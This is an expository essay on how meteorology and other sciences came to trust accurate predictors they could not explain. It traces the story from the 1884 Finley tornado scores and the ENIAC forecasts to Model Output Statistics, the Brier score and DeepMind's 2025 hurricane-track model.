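# How scientific communities came to accept accurate predictors they could not explain

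## What it means to trust a predictor nobody can explain

A predictor is any procedure that turns data about a case into a forecast or an estimate. Some predictors are short formulas. Others are physics-based models, which compute their output from stated physical equations, usually with approximations. A growing number are learned models, in which a machine-learning algorithm fits the rules to data and nobody writes them down. Weather forecasting, medicine, protein science and materials science now rely on predictors whose accuracy their users cannot fully explain. This situation first arose with large computer simulations, before machine learning, but learned models have made it common.

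On the morning of 25 October 2025, Tropical Storm Melissa was barely moving in the sea southeast of Jamaica, and computer models disagreed about its track over the next day and a half. Physics-based models had it drifting west-northwest towards the island. Two machine-learning models, one from Google DeepMind and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), had it heading west or even west-southwest. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) records that the forecaster on duty, Papin, moved the official track slightly south for the first day or two and gave credence to the machine-learning models because they had predicted storm tracks best so far that season. The steering winds also pointed a little south of west, but Papin justified trusting the models by their record, without explaining how they had arrived at their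 forecasts.

Papin did not fully trust DeepMind's model. About 40 of the 50 runs in its ensemble, a set of forecasts showing the range of possible outcomes, predicted that Melissa would reach Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale. Papin was not ready to forecast that and predicted a high Category 4 instead.

### Three missing explanations

A year later, Meszaros (2026) asked meteorologists about the DeepMind model for *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, called it the best-performing computer model forecasters had ever seen, and added, "We don't know why they might get a forecast right." He said they also don't know why it might get one wrong. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, said he was a little uncomfortable with that.

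Someone who asks "why" about a storm forecast may want to know how the computation got from this morning's data to this track, why this sort of method does well over hundreds of forecasts, or why the storm itself turns where predicted. People who complain of a "black box" often run these questions together, but a predictor can be fully understood in one of these respects and not in another.

CLIPER5, a formula that the Hurricane Center keeps for comparison, predicts a storm's path from its current motion and how past storms moved. Its steps are ordinary arithmetic, and its modest accuracy is easy to explain, since storms tend to continue on their current course. It uses no data on the current state of the atmosphere, so it cannot be used to explain why a storm turns.

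Numerical weather prediction, the physics-based method, is nearly the reverse. The equations of atmospheric motion are in textbooks, and a meteorologist can use them to explain why a storm turns. For example, Papin expected a trough of low pressure over the southeastern United States to open a gap north of Melissa and draw the storm northeast. But nobody can follow the calculation itself, because it has too many steps.

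Even when scientists know a model's equations, they may be unable to explain its accuracy. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, describe simulations of the hot gas around the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Physicists wrote down the equations and compared the simulations with eleven facts drawn from observation. None of the standard simulations matched all eleven. Six variants with altered assumptions did at first, but each failed at least one test when the physicists ran it for longer. Doboszewski and Elder argue that the scientists also cannot confidently say which features of a simulation account for its successes and failures. They quote the philosopher Eric Winsberg making much the same point about climate models.

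A learned model usually lacks all three explanations. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that an algorithm extracts relationships among pressure, wind, temperature and other variables from decades of global data, and the learned weather model applies those relationships to today's conditions. This describes the procedure but does not explain why a model predicts a particular storm track. Hogsett adds that researchers are still working on why a model produces the answer it does.

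The designers of a neural network (a learned model built from layers of simple connected units) can inspect every number in it at every moment of training and still not understand how it learned, as Stein and Raidl (2026) point out in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. They trace this to three features of training: small changes in the starting values can lead to very different results, each adjustment feeds back into the next, and how learning proceeds depends on the particular data. Because training cannot work without these features, they suspect that some of the opacity may be permanent.

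The word "usually" is needed, though, because the general accuracy of neural networks is less mysterious than it was. Their makers have long wondered why networks with more adjustable numbers than training examples do well on new cases, when classical statistics seemed to predict that they would only memorise the old ones. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that much of this behaviour also appears in simple linear models and can be explained by mathematical frameworks that are decades old. It also concedes that other features of these networks are distinctive and still poorly understood. Even a forecaster who knew why networks do well on new cases would still be unable to say why Melissa's track bent south. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) treats these as separate problems for that reason.

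### Humphreys's definition of opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of opacity into the philosophy of science while writing about computer simulation. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps one would need to examine to justify the result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys considers most simulations essentially opaque because they involve more computations than any person or group could reproduce. According to Humphreys, part of the process of applying a theory first moved completely beyond human reach in the 1940s, with electronic computers such as ENIAC. ENIAC later produced the first computer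 weather forecasts.

*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) stresses that the impossibility in this definition is practical rather than logical, because it depends on a person's limited time, money and computing power. Opacity is also relative, so a predictor may be opaque to one group and clear to another. Doboszewski and Elder give the example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. It is opaque to defendants because its owner keeps it secret, and its documentation suggests that it would not otherwise be especially hard to understand. Disclosure would remove that kind of opacity, but it would do little to make a deep neural network understandable.

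Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys never specifies which elements of a process are relevant. If they are large chunks, such as the state of the simulated atmosphere at each hour, a scientist can inspect them all and the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions and multiplications, nobody can know them all, but it is hard to see why anybody should need to, any more than a biologist needs to know every detail of a microscope. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition seems better for comparing predictors across sciences, since it allows for degrees of opacity and covers cases in which every step is visible but nobody understands the result.

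### How to score what one cannot explain

People can check whether a predictor is right even if they cannot explain how it works. Validation means testing whether it is accurate enough for a stated use. Weather services compare forecasts with outcomes and call this "verification".

An error means little by itself. In the 2025 Atlantic season the DeepMind model's forecasts of a storm's position two days ahead were off by 41.4 nautical miles on average (about 77 kilometres). Whether that is good depends on how hard the storms were to forecast, so one needs a baseline, a simple rival that a predictor must beat. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, use CLIPER5 for this at the Hurricane Center, and treat its accuracy as the level of no skill. On the same 135 forecasts CLIPER5 missed by 191.0 nautical miles. The skill score is the share of the baseline's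 error that the predictor removes:

skill = 1 − (predictor's error / baseline's error)

For the DeepMind model, this gives 1 − (41.4 / 191.0), or about 0.78. The human forecasters' official track, with an error of 49.2, scores 0.74. A perfect forecast scores 1, one that matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

The choice of score can determine whether forecasts appear to have improved. Official forecasts of storms' wind speed two days ahead had an average error of 13.7 knots in 2025, up from 10.0 over the previous five years. Yet their skill, the percentage by which their error was smaller than the baseline's, rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. The baseline's error had risen from 16.5 knots to 23.1 because so many storms strengthened abruptly.

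A predictor that states probabilities should also be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the events happen. Of 100 events given a 70% chance, about 70 should happen. Forecasters at the Hurricane Center give each patch of disturbed weather a probability of becoming a tropical cyclone. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the Center's 664 two-day forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 were generally well calibrated, though storms formed somewhat more often than stated when the forecasters said 70 to 90%. A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. If one disturbance in five becomes a storm, a forecaster who says "20%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which disturbances will become storms. Calibration still matters in cases like Melissa's, because whether 40 runs out of 50 should count as an 80% chance depends on how often such forecasts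 have come true over many storms.

A predictor may also score well on old cases by luck, if people tried enough predictors to find it. If 1,024 rules guess at random on ten past events with yes-or-no outcomes, on average one rule will match all ten, and its chance of getting the eleventh right is still one in two. A blind test guards against this by collecting predictions before the predictors' makers can know the answers. Hurricane forecasts are always blind because forecasters issue them before the storm has moved, and the Hurricane Center scores the original forecast even if it later issued a special update. Other fields have to arrange blind tests, as biologists did with the one in which DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold became well known in 2020.

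Even a blind test measures a predictor's accuracy only on the kinds of cases it includes. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a predictor was built or tested on and those on which people use it. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, mentions networks that sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer by picking up non-medical information. As an invented example, suppose a hospital has 100 scans, half showing tumours, and a printed mark from one machine appears on 45 of the tumour scans and 5 of the healthy ones. The rule "mark means tumour" is right 90 times out of 100, and would do equally well in a blind test on new scans from the same hospital. At a second hospital, where no machine prints the mark, the rule labels every scan healthy. If half the patients there have tumours, it is right 50 times out of 100 and misses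 every tumour.

By these standards, Papin's evidence in October 2025 was decent but thin. The forecasts were blind and the baseline was fair, but the season's comparison covered about eleven storms, and successive forecasts of one storm are hardly independent. At five days, the official track was also slightly better than the DeepMind model's. Papin was warning of what could be the strongest direct landfall in Jamaica's records, and average performance on ordinary storms is indirect evidence of how well a model will forecast such a storm. The record has since grown. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reported in September 2026 that the model was again ahead of all other publicly available track guidance in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

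### Accepting a predictor without believing it

Accepting a predictor for a stated use means being willing to act on its output for that purpose, whereas believing it means thinking that it describes nature correctly. The Melissa forecast shows that a forecaster can do one without the other. Papin accepted the track of learned models that contain no stated physics. Nobody doubts the physics behind the GFS, the US weather service's own model, but Papin set aside its track because it had been an outlier to the east ever since the storm formed.

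Acceptance is also narrower than belief, because people accept a predictor for a particular use. ECMWF's physics-based model had about two thirds less error than the baseline on two-day storm tracks in the 2025 Atlantic season. Its two-day wind speed forecasts were worse than the baseline's, with an error of 24.3 knots against 22.9. A forecaster can sensibly rely on the model for track and ignore it for wind speed. The same applies to the DeepMind model. It had the best track forecast for Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, but Meszaros reports that it was less accurate on the storm's strength than the Hurricane Center's own forecast, which blends several models.

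Ratti finds a similar division in cancer research. A learned model too complex to interpret can still sort tumours into molecular types, and biologists can check the sorting against clinical and laboratory measurements. The same model is of little use for explaining a cancer, because biologists expect an explanation to describe a mechanism with identifiable parts and how those parts relate. The statistician Leo Breiman, who invented the random forest learning method, argued in 2001 for a style of modelling whose only aim is a function that predicts well. Ratti worries that accepting such tools may change a science's aims, and that biologists who set out to find mechanisms may come to value prediction more because the tools are good at it. Philosophers disagree about what justifies relying on a predictor nobody can explain.

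Scientists have meanwhile come to trust predictors they cannot explain. Hogsett describes 2024 and 2025 at the Hurricane Center as years of learning about the new models and building trust in them. In August 2026 Blake and Evans (2026), in *Tropical Storm Iselle Discussion Number 10*, shifted the official track of a weakening Pacific storm towards the equator, closest to the DeepMind ensemble mean, without defending the model. Ten months earlier, Papin had still given a reason for trusting it. The question for each science that has come to rely on an opaque predictor, and now for research that AI systems produce, is what evidence moved its practitioners from doubt to that kind of routine use.

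## How computer weather forecasts were accepted, 1884–1975

Forecasters argued about how to score weather forecasts long before computers made any. In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, which then ran the national weather service, published the results of an experiment in predicting tornadoes. From March to May he had used surface weather maps to mark each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States as favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes over the next 8 or 16 hours. By his count, more than 95% of the forecasts were generally correct.

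Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, sets out the pooled results as a table of forecasts against outcomes:

| | Tornado reported | No tornado reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley had 28 hits, 72 false alarms, 23 misses and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, so 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

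Finley's forecasts still had some value. When he forecast a tornado, observers reported one 28% of the time, compared with 1.8% of the time overall. He also warned that the 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. The score was flawed because it gave as much credit for predicting a quiet afternoon, which anyone could have done, as for predicting a tornado.

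Gilbert's replacement took away the hits that luck would supply. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 100 × 51 / 2,803, or 1.8, would have coincided with a tornado. Gilbert subtracted this from the 28 hits, and also from the 123 occasions on which there was either a tornado forecast or a tornado, and divided one by the other:

(28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) ≈ 0.216

The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different score that November. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which Finley had raised a false alarm. This gives 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523. A forecaster who always says "no tornado" gets zero on both Gilbert's score and Peirce's. Finley's two scores differ so much mainly because of how they count his 72 false alarms. These are a tiny share of the 2,752 tornado-free cases, so they barely lower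 Peirce's score, but they make up most of the 123 cases in the denominator of Gilbert's.

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle offered a third score, which gave Finley 0.142, and doubted that any single number could adequately score forecasts of more than two kinds of weather. In 1889 H. H. Clayton added that forecasts are valuable only when they beat what people could predict from knowing their local climate. So the idea of comparing forecasts with a baseline was in print sixty years before the first computer forecast. Murphy notes that later meteorologists rediscovered several of these scores and still use them under other names.

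### Four forecasts on ENIAC

Forecasters in the following decades mostly extrapolated from the movement of weather systems between successive maps, using a few physical rules and a lot of experience. The Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed in 1904 that they could instead calculate the weather from the equations of motion. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English scientist, tried this by hand during the First World War, but his six-hour forecast was quite unrealistic. In 1950 a group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney and the mathematician John von Neumann tried again on the ENIAC computer.

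They chose a much simpler equation than Richardson's. The barotropic vorticity equation treats the atmosphere as a single layer of air moving horizontally. Vorticity is a measure of spin, and the equation states that each parcel of air keeps its total spin as it moves:

spin relative to the ground + spin from the Earth's rotation = constant

In the northern hemisphere the second term grows towards the pole, so air moving north must lose some of its own anticlockwise spin, and air moving south gains some. The model includes only this effect and the movement of spin from place to place by the wind. It has no rain, heating or vertical structure.

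*The ENIAC Forecasts* (Lynch, 2008) describes the calculation. The group began with the Weather Bureau's hand-drawn chart of the height at which the air pressure is 500 hectopascals, roughly five and a half kilometres up. They read off the height at 19 × 16 grid points, spaced 736 kilometres apart at the North Pole and 494 at 20°N. Wind at that level blows roughly along the height contours, and faster where they are close together, so the heights give both the wind and its spin. ENIAC computed how fast the wind was carrying spin into or out of each point, solved a second equation to turn the change in spin into a change in height, and updated the heights to one, two or three hours later. It repeated this until it reached 24 hours. Heights along the edge of the grid stayed fixed.

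Five meteorologists ran the machine at Aberdeen, Maryland, for 33 days and nights from 5 March 1950, and punched about 100,000 cards. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute. Every step was simple, but von Neumann estimated that one person would have needed five years to do the computations by hand, so their length made them difficult to check. It was harder to explain why such a crude equation worked at all. Most meteorologists had thought it too idealised for practical forecasting, and Charney later recalled that the group were "all rather surprised" by how good the predictions were.

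The evidence was thin by later standards. All four forecasts started from charts of January and February 1949, so the weather had already happened and the test was not blind. Charney and his colleagues compared the forecast maps with the real ones by eye. They judged the forecast from 5 January "uniformly poor", because it moved a deep storm over the United States too slowly and distorted its shape. Charney sent the results to Richardson, who asked his wife Dorothy to judge for each case whether the computed map or the unchanged starting map was the better forecast. She thought the computed maps were slightly better on average. Richardson called the results "an enormous scientific advance" over his own.

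### Lynch's re-run and the S1 score

Dorothy Richardson's comparison was sound, because persistence, the forecast that tomorrow's map will look like today's, is a standard baseline for a 24-hour forecast. Lynch repeated the comparison quantitatively. He programmed the original method, ran it on a modern reconstruction of the 1949 weather, and scored the four resulting forecasts against persistence in two ways.

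Root-mean-square error is the more familiar score: square the error at every point, average the squares and take the square root. The other, S1, dates from 1947, when the US weather service wanted to grade its own forecasters, and S. Teweles and H. Wobus published it in 1954. It ignores the pressure at each place and looks only at the differences between neighbouring places, since these drive the wind:

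S1 = 100 × (sum of the errors in the forecast differences) / (sum of the larger difference, forecast or observed, for each pair)

Suppose the observed pressure differences between three pairs of neighbouring stations are 10, 4 and 6 hectopascals, and the forecast differences are 6, 4 and 8. The errors are 4, 0 and 2, which add up to 6. The larger of the observed and forecast values for each pair is 10, 4 and 8, which add up to 22. S1 is then 100 × 6 / 22, or about 27. A perfect forecast scores 0, and lower is better.

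Lynch's results, with the better of each pair being the lower, were:

| Forecast | RMS error, computer (m) | RMS error, persistence (m) | S1, computer | S1, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 95 | 61 | 62 |
| 2 | 99 | 115 | 46 | 63 |
| 3 | 93 | 89 | 46 | 58 |
| 4 | 82 | 81 | 39 | 50 |

Persistence had a lower root-mean-square error than the computer in three of the four cases, though two of those were nearly ties. The computer had the better S1 score in all four, by a wide margin in three.

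The two scores conflict because the computed heights were on average 31 to 56 metres too high or too low. A forecast that puts the pressure 5 hectopascals too high everywhere has a root-mean-square error of 5 hectopascals but an S1 of 0, because it gets every difference in pressure between places right. Removing the average error from Lynch's figures leaves errors of about 98, 94, 86 and 72 metres for the computer, against 95, 115, 87 and 81 for persistence. The computer then does better in three of the four cases, one of them by less than a metre. The ENIAC group had predicted the shape of the flow fairly well but its overall level badly. S1 seems the fairer score for someone who wants to know the wind, but four cases are very few, and nobody in 1950 had calculated either score for them.

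### Why the richer models failed first

The Weather Bureau, the Air Force and the Navy set up a Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit in July 1954 to turn the experiment into a daily service. The unit used an IBM 701 computer and began with the best physical model available, a three-level model by Charney. Unlike a single-layer model, it could represent storms that grow by drawing on temperature contrasts. The unit issued its first operational forecast on 6 May 1955.

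The Environmental Modeling Center's *Our History*, the weather service's own account, calls the three-level model's results "very disappointing and not usable by forecasters". The unit replaced it with a two-level model, which also failed, and then went back to the single-layer barotropic model. This failed at first too, but *The Development and Success of NCEP's Global Forecast System* (White, Yang and Tallapragada, 2018) explains that it was simple enough for the staff to find out what was wrong and fix it. By 1958 they had better numerical approximations, a grid covering much more of the northern hemisphere, and a program that prepared the starting chart from observations, a job previously done by hand. With a faster computer, the IBM 704, the model produced charts in time for forecasters to use, and these clearly improved forecasts of the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface.

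One of the faults was that the early models derived the wind using a textbook approximation, the geostrophic wind, which can be stronger than the true wind. Norman Phillips, who had worked with Charney, later re-ran a forecast of a severe storm of November 1950 with a two-level model and traced large errors to this excess. Rewriting the equation in terms of a stream function, a quantity whose contours the air follows, markedly improved the forecast. George Cressman, the unit's first director, recalled that the same change partly corrected a false distortion of the flow at low latitudes. When Lynch applied it to the four ENIAC cases, the root-mean-square error fell in all of them, by enough to beat persistence in three.

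A fault of this kind is presumably easier to isolate in a model with one layer and one mechanism than in a model where errors also pass between levels. This is a practical argument for models that people can follow, distinct from the usual one about justification. The 1955 model had better physics than the 1958 model, and meteorologists could give better reasons for believing in it, but forecasters had no use for it because its charts were bad. Understanding the simpler model helped the staff repair it, and its charts became worth using. Lynch reports that the single-layer equation continued to provide useful guidance (machine output that human forecasters may accept or change) for almost a decade.

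### Arakawa's device

Longer simulations had a different problem. In 1956 Phillips built the first computer model of the atmosphere's general circulation to produce something like real weather maps. After about twenty simulated days the flow began to look strange, and by day thirty the values were impossible on Earth. Lilly (2007), in *Non-linear Computational Instability*, recalls that instabilities like this plagued the early modellers, who did not understand them well. Phillips first suspected rounding errors, but the usual remedies did not help.

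He eventually found that the grid was the cause. A grid cannot represent waves shorter than two grid intervals, so they appear as longer ones. For example, a wave 600 kilometres long, sampled every 500 kilometres, looks like a wave 3,000 kilometres long. The calculation adds energy to this false wave at each step, and the energy grows without limit.

Akio Arakawa, a Japanese meteorologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, looked for a way of doing the arithmetic that would prevent this. *Computational Design for Long-Term Numerical Integration of the Equations of Fluid Motion* (Arakawa, 1966) starts from a property of the exact equation. In a closed region of two-dimensional flow, the average kinetic energy and the average squared vorticity, which meteorologists call enstrophy, never change. Together they fix the average size of the eddies, so the energy cannot all move into small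 ones. The usual way of replacing the equation with differences between grid points conserves neither average.

Arakawa required that when one grid point gains enstrophy or energy from a neighbour, the neighbour loses the same amount. He took several standard ways of writing the term for how the wind carries spin, all equally accurate by the usual measure, and worked out which weighted average would meet this requirement. Conserving enstrophy requires equal weights on the first and second versions, and conserving energy requires equal weights on the first and third. To conserve both, he gave each of these three versions a weight of one third and left out a fourth.

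Arakawa began presenting the idea at conferences in 1962. According to *Arakawa's Computation Device*, from the American Institute of Physics, some colleagues were enthusiastic and others found it implausible. They objected that the real atmosphere does not conserve enstrophy, so a model should not force it to. Arakawa agreed that the atmosphere does not, but replied that this was only a device to make the calculation behave more realistically. The modelling community was so small that everyone already knew and used the scheme by the time he published it. Many other models later adopted it, including a climate model that James Hansen's group at NASA began in the 1970s, whose very coarse grid worked partly because of it.

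Modellers had a partial explanation for why the scheme worked. Arakawa had shown mathematically why it prevents the instability in two-dimensional flow, an idealised case in which conservation holds. He could not show that an arithmetic rule borrowed from idealised flow would make a model of the real, heated, three-dimensional atmosphere more accurate. Modellers accepted that because their simulations stopped blowing up and looked right. They used the rule without believing that it described nature. Running stably is also a weaker test than predicting correctly, and Küppers and Lenhard (2005) argue in *Validation of Simulation* that, in general, checking a simulation's numerical methods does not settle whether its results are valid.

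### What the official scores recorded

Weather forecasts had the advantage of a long record of scores. Hirano's *The Limited-Area Fine-Mesh Model 36-Hour S1 Score Record* gives the official annual averages of the US National Meteorological Center, the joint unit's civilian successor. The average S1 score for the surface pressure map fell from 65.3 in 1948 to 34.4 in 1993.

Forecasts improved earlier at the 500-hectopascal level than at the surface. The 500-hectopascal score dropped from 51.7 in 1957 to 45.2 in 1959. The surface score was still 64.2 in 1959, after the computer had been useful for a year, and fell substantially only during the 1960s, to 51.6 in 1969. This fits the barotropic model, which predicted the flow at 500 hectopascals and did not represent the ground.

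Until February 1975 these are scores of charts that people drew. From July 1966 those people had charts from a six-layer model which used something much closer to Richardson's full equations, and Hirano compares the two. His skill scores, in per cent, take the average human S1 from before that date as the baseline:

| Surface forecasts, July 1966 to February 1975 | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
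|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters with guidance | 14.9 | 16.8 | 17.8 | 15.5 |
| Model alone | 7.8 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 9.2 |

In most seasons, the forecasters improved on the old scores by about twice as much as the model did. Hirano concludes that the guidance made human forecasts better, and the timing supports this, since the human scores had hardly changed in the decade to 1958.

But the comparison somewhat favors the forecasters, because their charts were 30-hour forecasts and the model's were 36-hour ones. Hirano (1992), in *The National Meteorological Center's historical 36- (30-) hour S1 score record*, explains that the service counted the 30 hours from the latest surface analysis, which in the early years came about three hours after the balloon soundings. The shorter lead must account for part of the gap, but the scores do not show how much, or how the same forecasters would have done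 in 1970 without a model. Observations were also improving. Winds were tracked from satellite pictures of clouds starting in 1967, and satellite temperature soundings began in 1969.

The S1 score drew some suspicion. Haering notes in *Long term S1 scores and their interpretation* that modellers in the United States and Canada had for years relied on it as their main evidence of progress, and that Canadian forecasters were still discussing what it meant. What counts as a good score has also changed. White and colleagues point out that 36-hour forecasts now score better than the level people considered perfect in 1954, because computers also draw the maps of current weather more precisely than people did.

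Skill at forecasting pressure maps was also a poor guide to skill at forecasting rain. Shuman (1977), in *Numerical Weather Prediction*, reports that skill at 500 hectopascals had doubled in twenty years, from about 30% to about 60%, and that circulation forecasts remained usable for about six days, up from three. Forecasts of whether it would rain improved until the mid-1960s and then levelled off for about a decade. Forecasts of how much rain would fall improved sharply around 1960, when a specialist group began working from the computer's output, but had barely improved since.

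### Was acceptance immediate?

Phillips, quoted by Lynch, wrote in 1990 that the ENIAC forecasts had plainly succeeded and that meteorologists began at once to accept "the idea of numerical prediction". Much supports this if "the idea" is taken literally. By about 1952 von Neumann and Charney had persuaded the Weather Bureau and the armed forces to plan a joint unit, and within a few years several countries had research groups. Sweden was the quickest to put the idea into practice. White and colleagues date its first operational forecast to late September 1954, months before the Americans, and from that December its air force ran a barotropic model for the North Atlantic three times a week. Even there, the civilian weather service did not start a long-term programme until 1961, according to Bengtsson, Gustafsson and colleagues (2016), in *The Meteorological Auto Code (MAC) and Numerical Weather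 Prediction (NWP) at SMHI*.

Accepting the forecasts took much longer, and for most of that time the accuracy record supported the doubters. According to the online history *Before 1955*, numerical methods did not begin to beat human forecasters for accuracy until well over a decade after 1955.

Britain's Meteorological Office was slow to accept computer forecasts. In its annual report for 1951–52, quoted in Martin-Nielsen's *Scientific forecasting?* (2017), the Office said there was no evidence yet that a computer would do as well as a conventional forecaster. Reginald Sutcliffe, the director of research, worried that recruits trained on computers would never acquire a real forecaster's feeling for weather systems. In 1960 he said he was "rather pleased" that numerical prediction was not yet a great success. Some of this resistance was professional pride, but the Office also tested the method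 in full real-time trials in 1960–61 and concluded that its computer was too slow and unreliable. By early 1965, new trials had shown that the computed charts were better than those its staff drew by hand, and that the Office could produce them routinely.

John Mason, a cloud physicist, became director that October. His senior staff wanted another six to twelve months of testing, but he overruled them and launched the service on 2 November 1965 at the Office's first press conference, before more than 100 journalists and cameramen. His deputy thought this a great risk to the Office's reputation. The computer correctly predicted cold winds and frost, and the newspapers approved. One correct forecast of frost in a British November is very weak evidence of accuracy, and the trials that year provided far better evidence. Mason also had reasons for the launch that had little to do with accuracy.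 He thought computers would make forecasting objective, and he wanted meteorology to have the standing of physics.

The forecasters were slower to accept the computer's charts. The Office's annual report at the start of 1967 described some of them as still treating the computer's chart as a second opinion and comparing it with their own "all the time". This was a sensible way to treat a new predictor, and it gave them a daily record of its failures. By the 1970s this resistance had almost disappeared. In the United States, the official S1 record has consisted of the models' own scores since October 1975, and within two years Leonard Snellman, a senior forecaster there, was warning that his colleagues had become too passive.

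## When forecasters should overrule the machine, 1972–2000

By the mid-1970s, American forecasters could defer to two kinds of machine output. A physics-based model supplied maps of pressure and wind, and a second set of equations turned its output into what the public wanted to know, such as the chance of rain in Seattle. Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry, of the Weather Service's Techniques Development Laboratory, described this method in 1972 and called it Model Output Statistics, or MOS.

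### Fitting the weather to the model's output

The model of the day was too coarse to forecast local weather directly. Its lowest layer was about 500 metres deep, and it gave output only every twelve hours. Dallavalle (2020), in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*, describes how Glahn and Lowry bridged the gap. They collected past forecasts from the model and matched them with the weather that observers then reported. A computer searched the model's variables for the one that best accounted for the reports, then for the one that added most to the first, and so on until further variables added little. The result was a regression equation:

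Y = a₀ + a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + … + aₖXₖ

Y is the local weather, the X's are mostly quantities that the model forecasts, and the a's are coefficients chosen to minimize the squared errors on past cases. For rain, Y is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not, so the equation gives roughly the probability of rain. In the first rain equations, every X was also 1 or 0, depending on whether a model variable passed a cutoff. An invented equation might start at 0.05, add 0.35 if the model forecasts humidity above 70%, and add 0.20 if it forecasts rising air, giving a day with both a 60% chance of rain.

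Anyone can follow this arithmetic, but it does not explain physically how humidity at a model's grid point leads to rain at an airport. The equation can even produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. Developers often chose candidate variables with physics in mind, but the weights came from the fit, and a large weight might reflect either how rain forms or a systematic error in the model.

The main advantage of MOS over its rival, the "perfect prog" method, was that it corrected for the model's errors. William Klein, who developed perfect prog and later directed the laboratory, fitted his equations to observed weather maps and then applied them to forecast maps. In *Operational NWP Postprocessing*, Glahn recounts an early test on rainfall in the Tennessee Valley. With observed maps, Klein's method predicted the right class of rainfall about two thirds of the time. With maps that forecasters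 had predicted, it was right about a quarter of the time and did worse than an official forecaster. MOS equations are fitted to forecasts, so they can correct for a model that is, say, always too damp over Oregon.

MOS equations suit only the model whose past forecasts they were fitted to. If modellers improve that model, the old corrections may be wrong, a problem known as distribution shift. Glahn and Lowry found a bias in their probabilities of snow and other frozen precipitation, and suspected that a change to the model partway through their data had caused it. NOAA's *What is MOS?* still lists model changes among the method's limitations, and adds that MOS cannot correct errors that occur only in particular weather situations. A forecaster who recognises such a situation has a good reason to overrule MOS.

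In January 1972 MOS rain probabilities replaced those that forecasters at the National Meteorological Center had produced by judgement for the whole country. Local forecasters received the MOS probabilities as guidance and issued their own.

### The Brier score

The Weather Service compared the two sets of probabilities with a score that Glenn Brier, a statistician at the Weather Bureau, had published in 1950. For rain it is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened:

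Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − x)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is the probability of rain, and x is 1 if it rained and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives 80%, 30% and 10% on three days and it rains only on the first. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and the score is their average, about 0.047. Lower is better. (Brier also counted the probability of no rain, which doubles every figure.)

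Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried about forecasters who "play the system" by working out which forecast would score best instead of saying what they expect. Squaring the difference removes the temptation. If rain really has probability q, the average score for saying p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change the second term on the right, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% therefore expects a score of 0.21 for saying 70%, 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.30 for saying 100%. If the score used absolute differences instead of squares, the forecaster would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, and could therefore get a better score by exaggerating.

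Brier illustrated the score with ten real forecasts, covering a period when it rained on three of the ten occasions. On the scale used here, the forecasts scored 0.095. Someone who said "30%" every time would have scored 0.21, but would have needed to know in advance how often it was going to rain. For routine work, the Weather Service used climatology as its baseline, which is how often it usually rains in a given place at that time of year.

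### The MAN/MOS programme

By this measure, the guidance became nearly as accurate as the forecasters who used it. In the Weather Service's Western Region, which had nine forecast offices from Seattle to Phoenix, the statistical rain probabilities of 1970–73 had about 17% less error than climatology. By the winter of 1974–75 the figure was over 25%, and the region's forecasters were only slightly better. MacDonald (1977), in *The MAN/MOS Program*, calls this small margin surprising, because the forecasters could see the MOS probability when they chose their own.

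*50 Years of Model Interpretation at the Meteorological Development Laboratory* (Glahn, 2022) describes an earlier test, around 1950, in which Jack Thompson, a forecaster in Los Angeles, gave colleagues the rain forecast from a set of statistical diagrams. His colleagues knew about the test and sometimes had newer data. The diagrams still did slightly better than the official forecasts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

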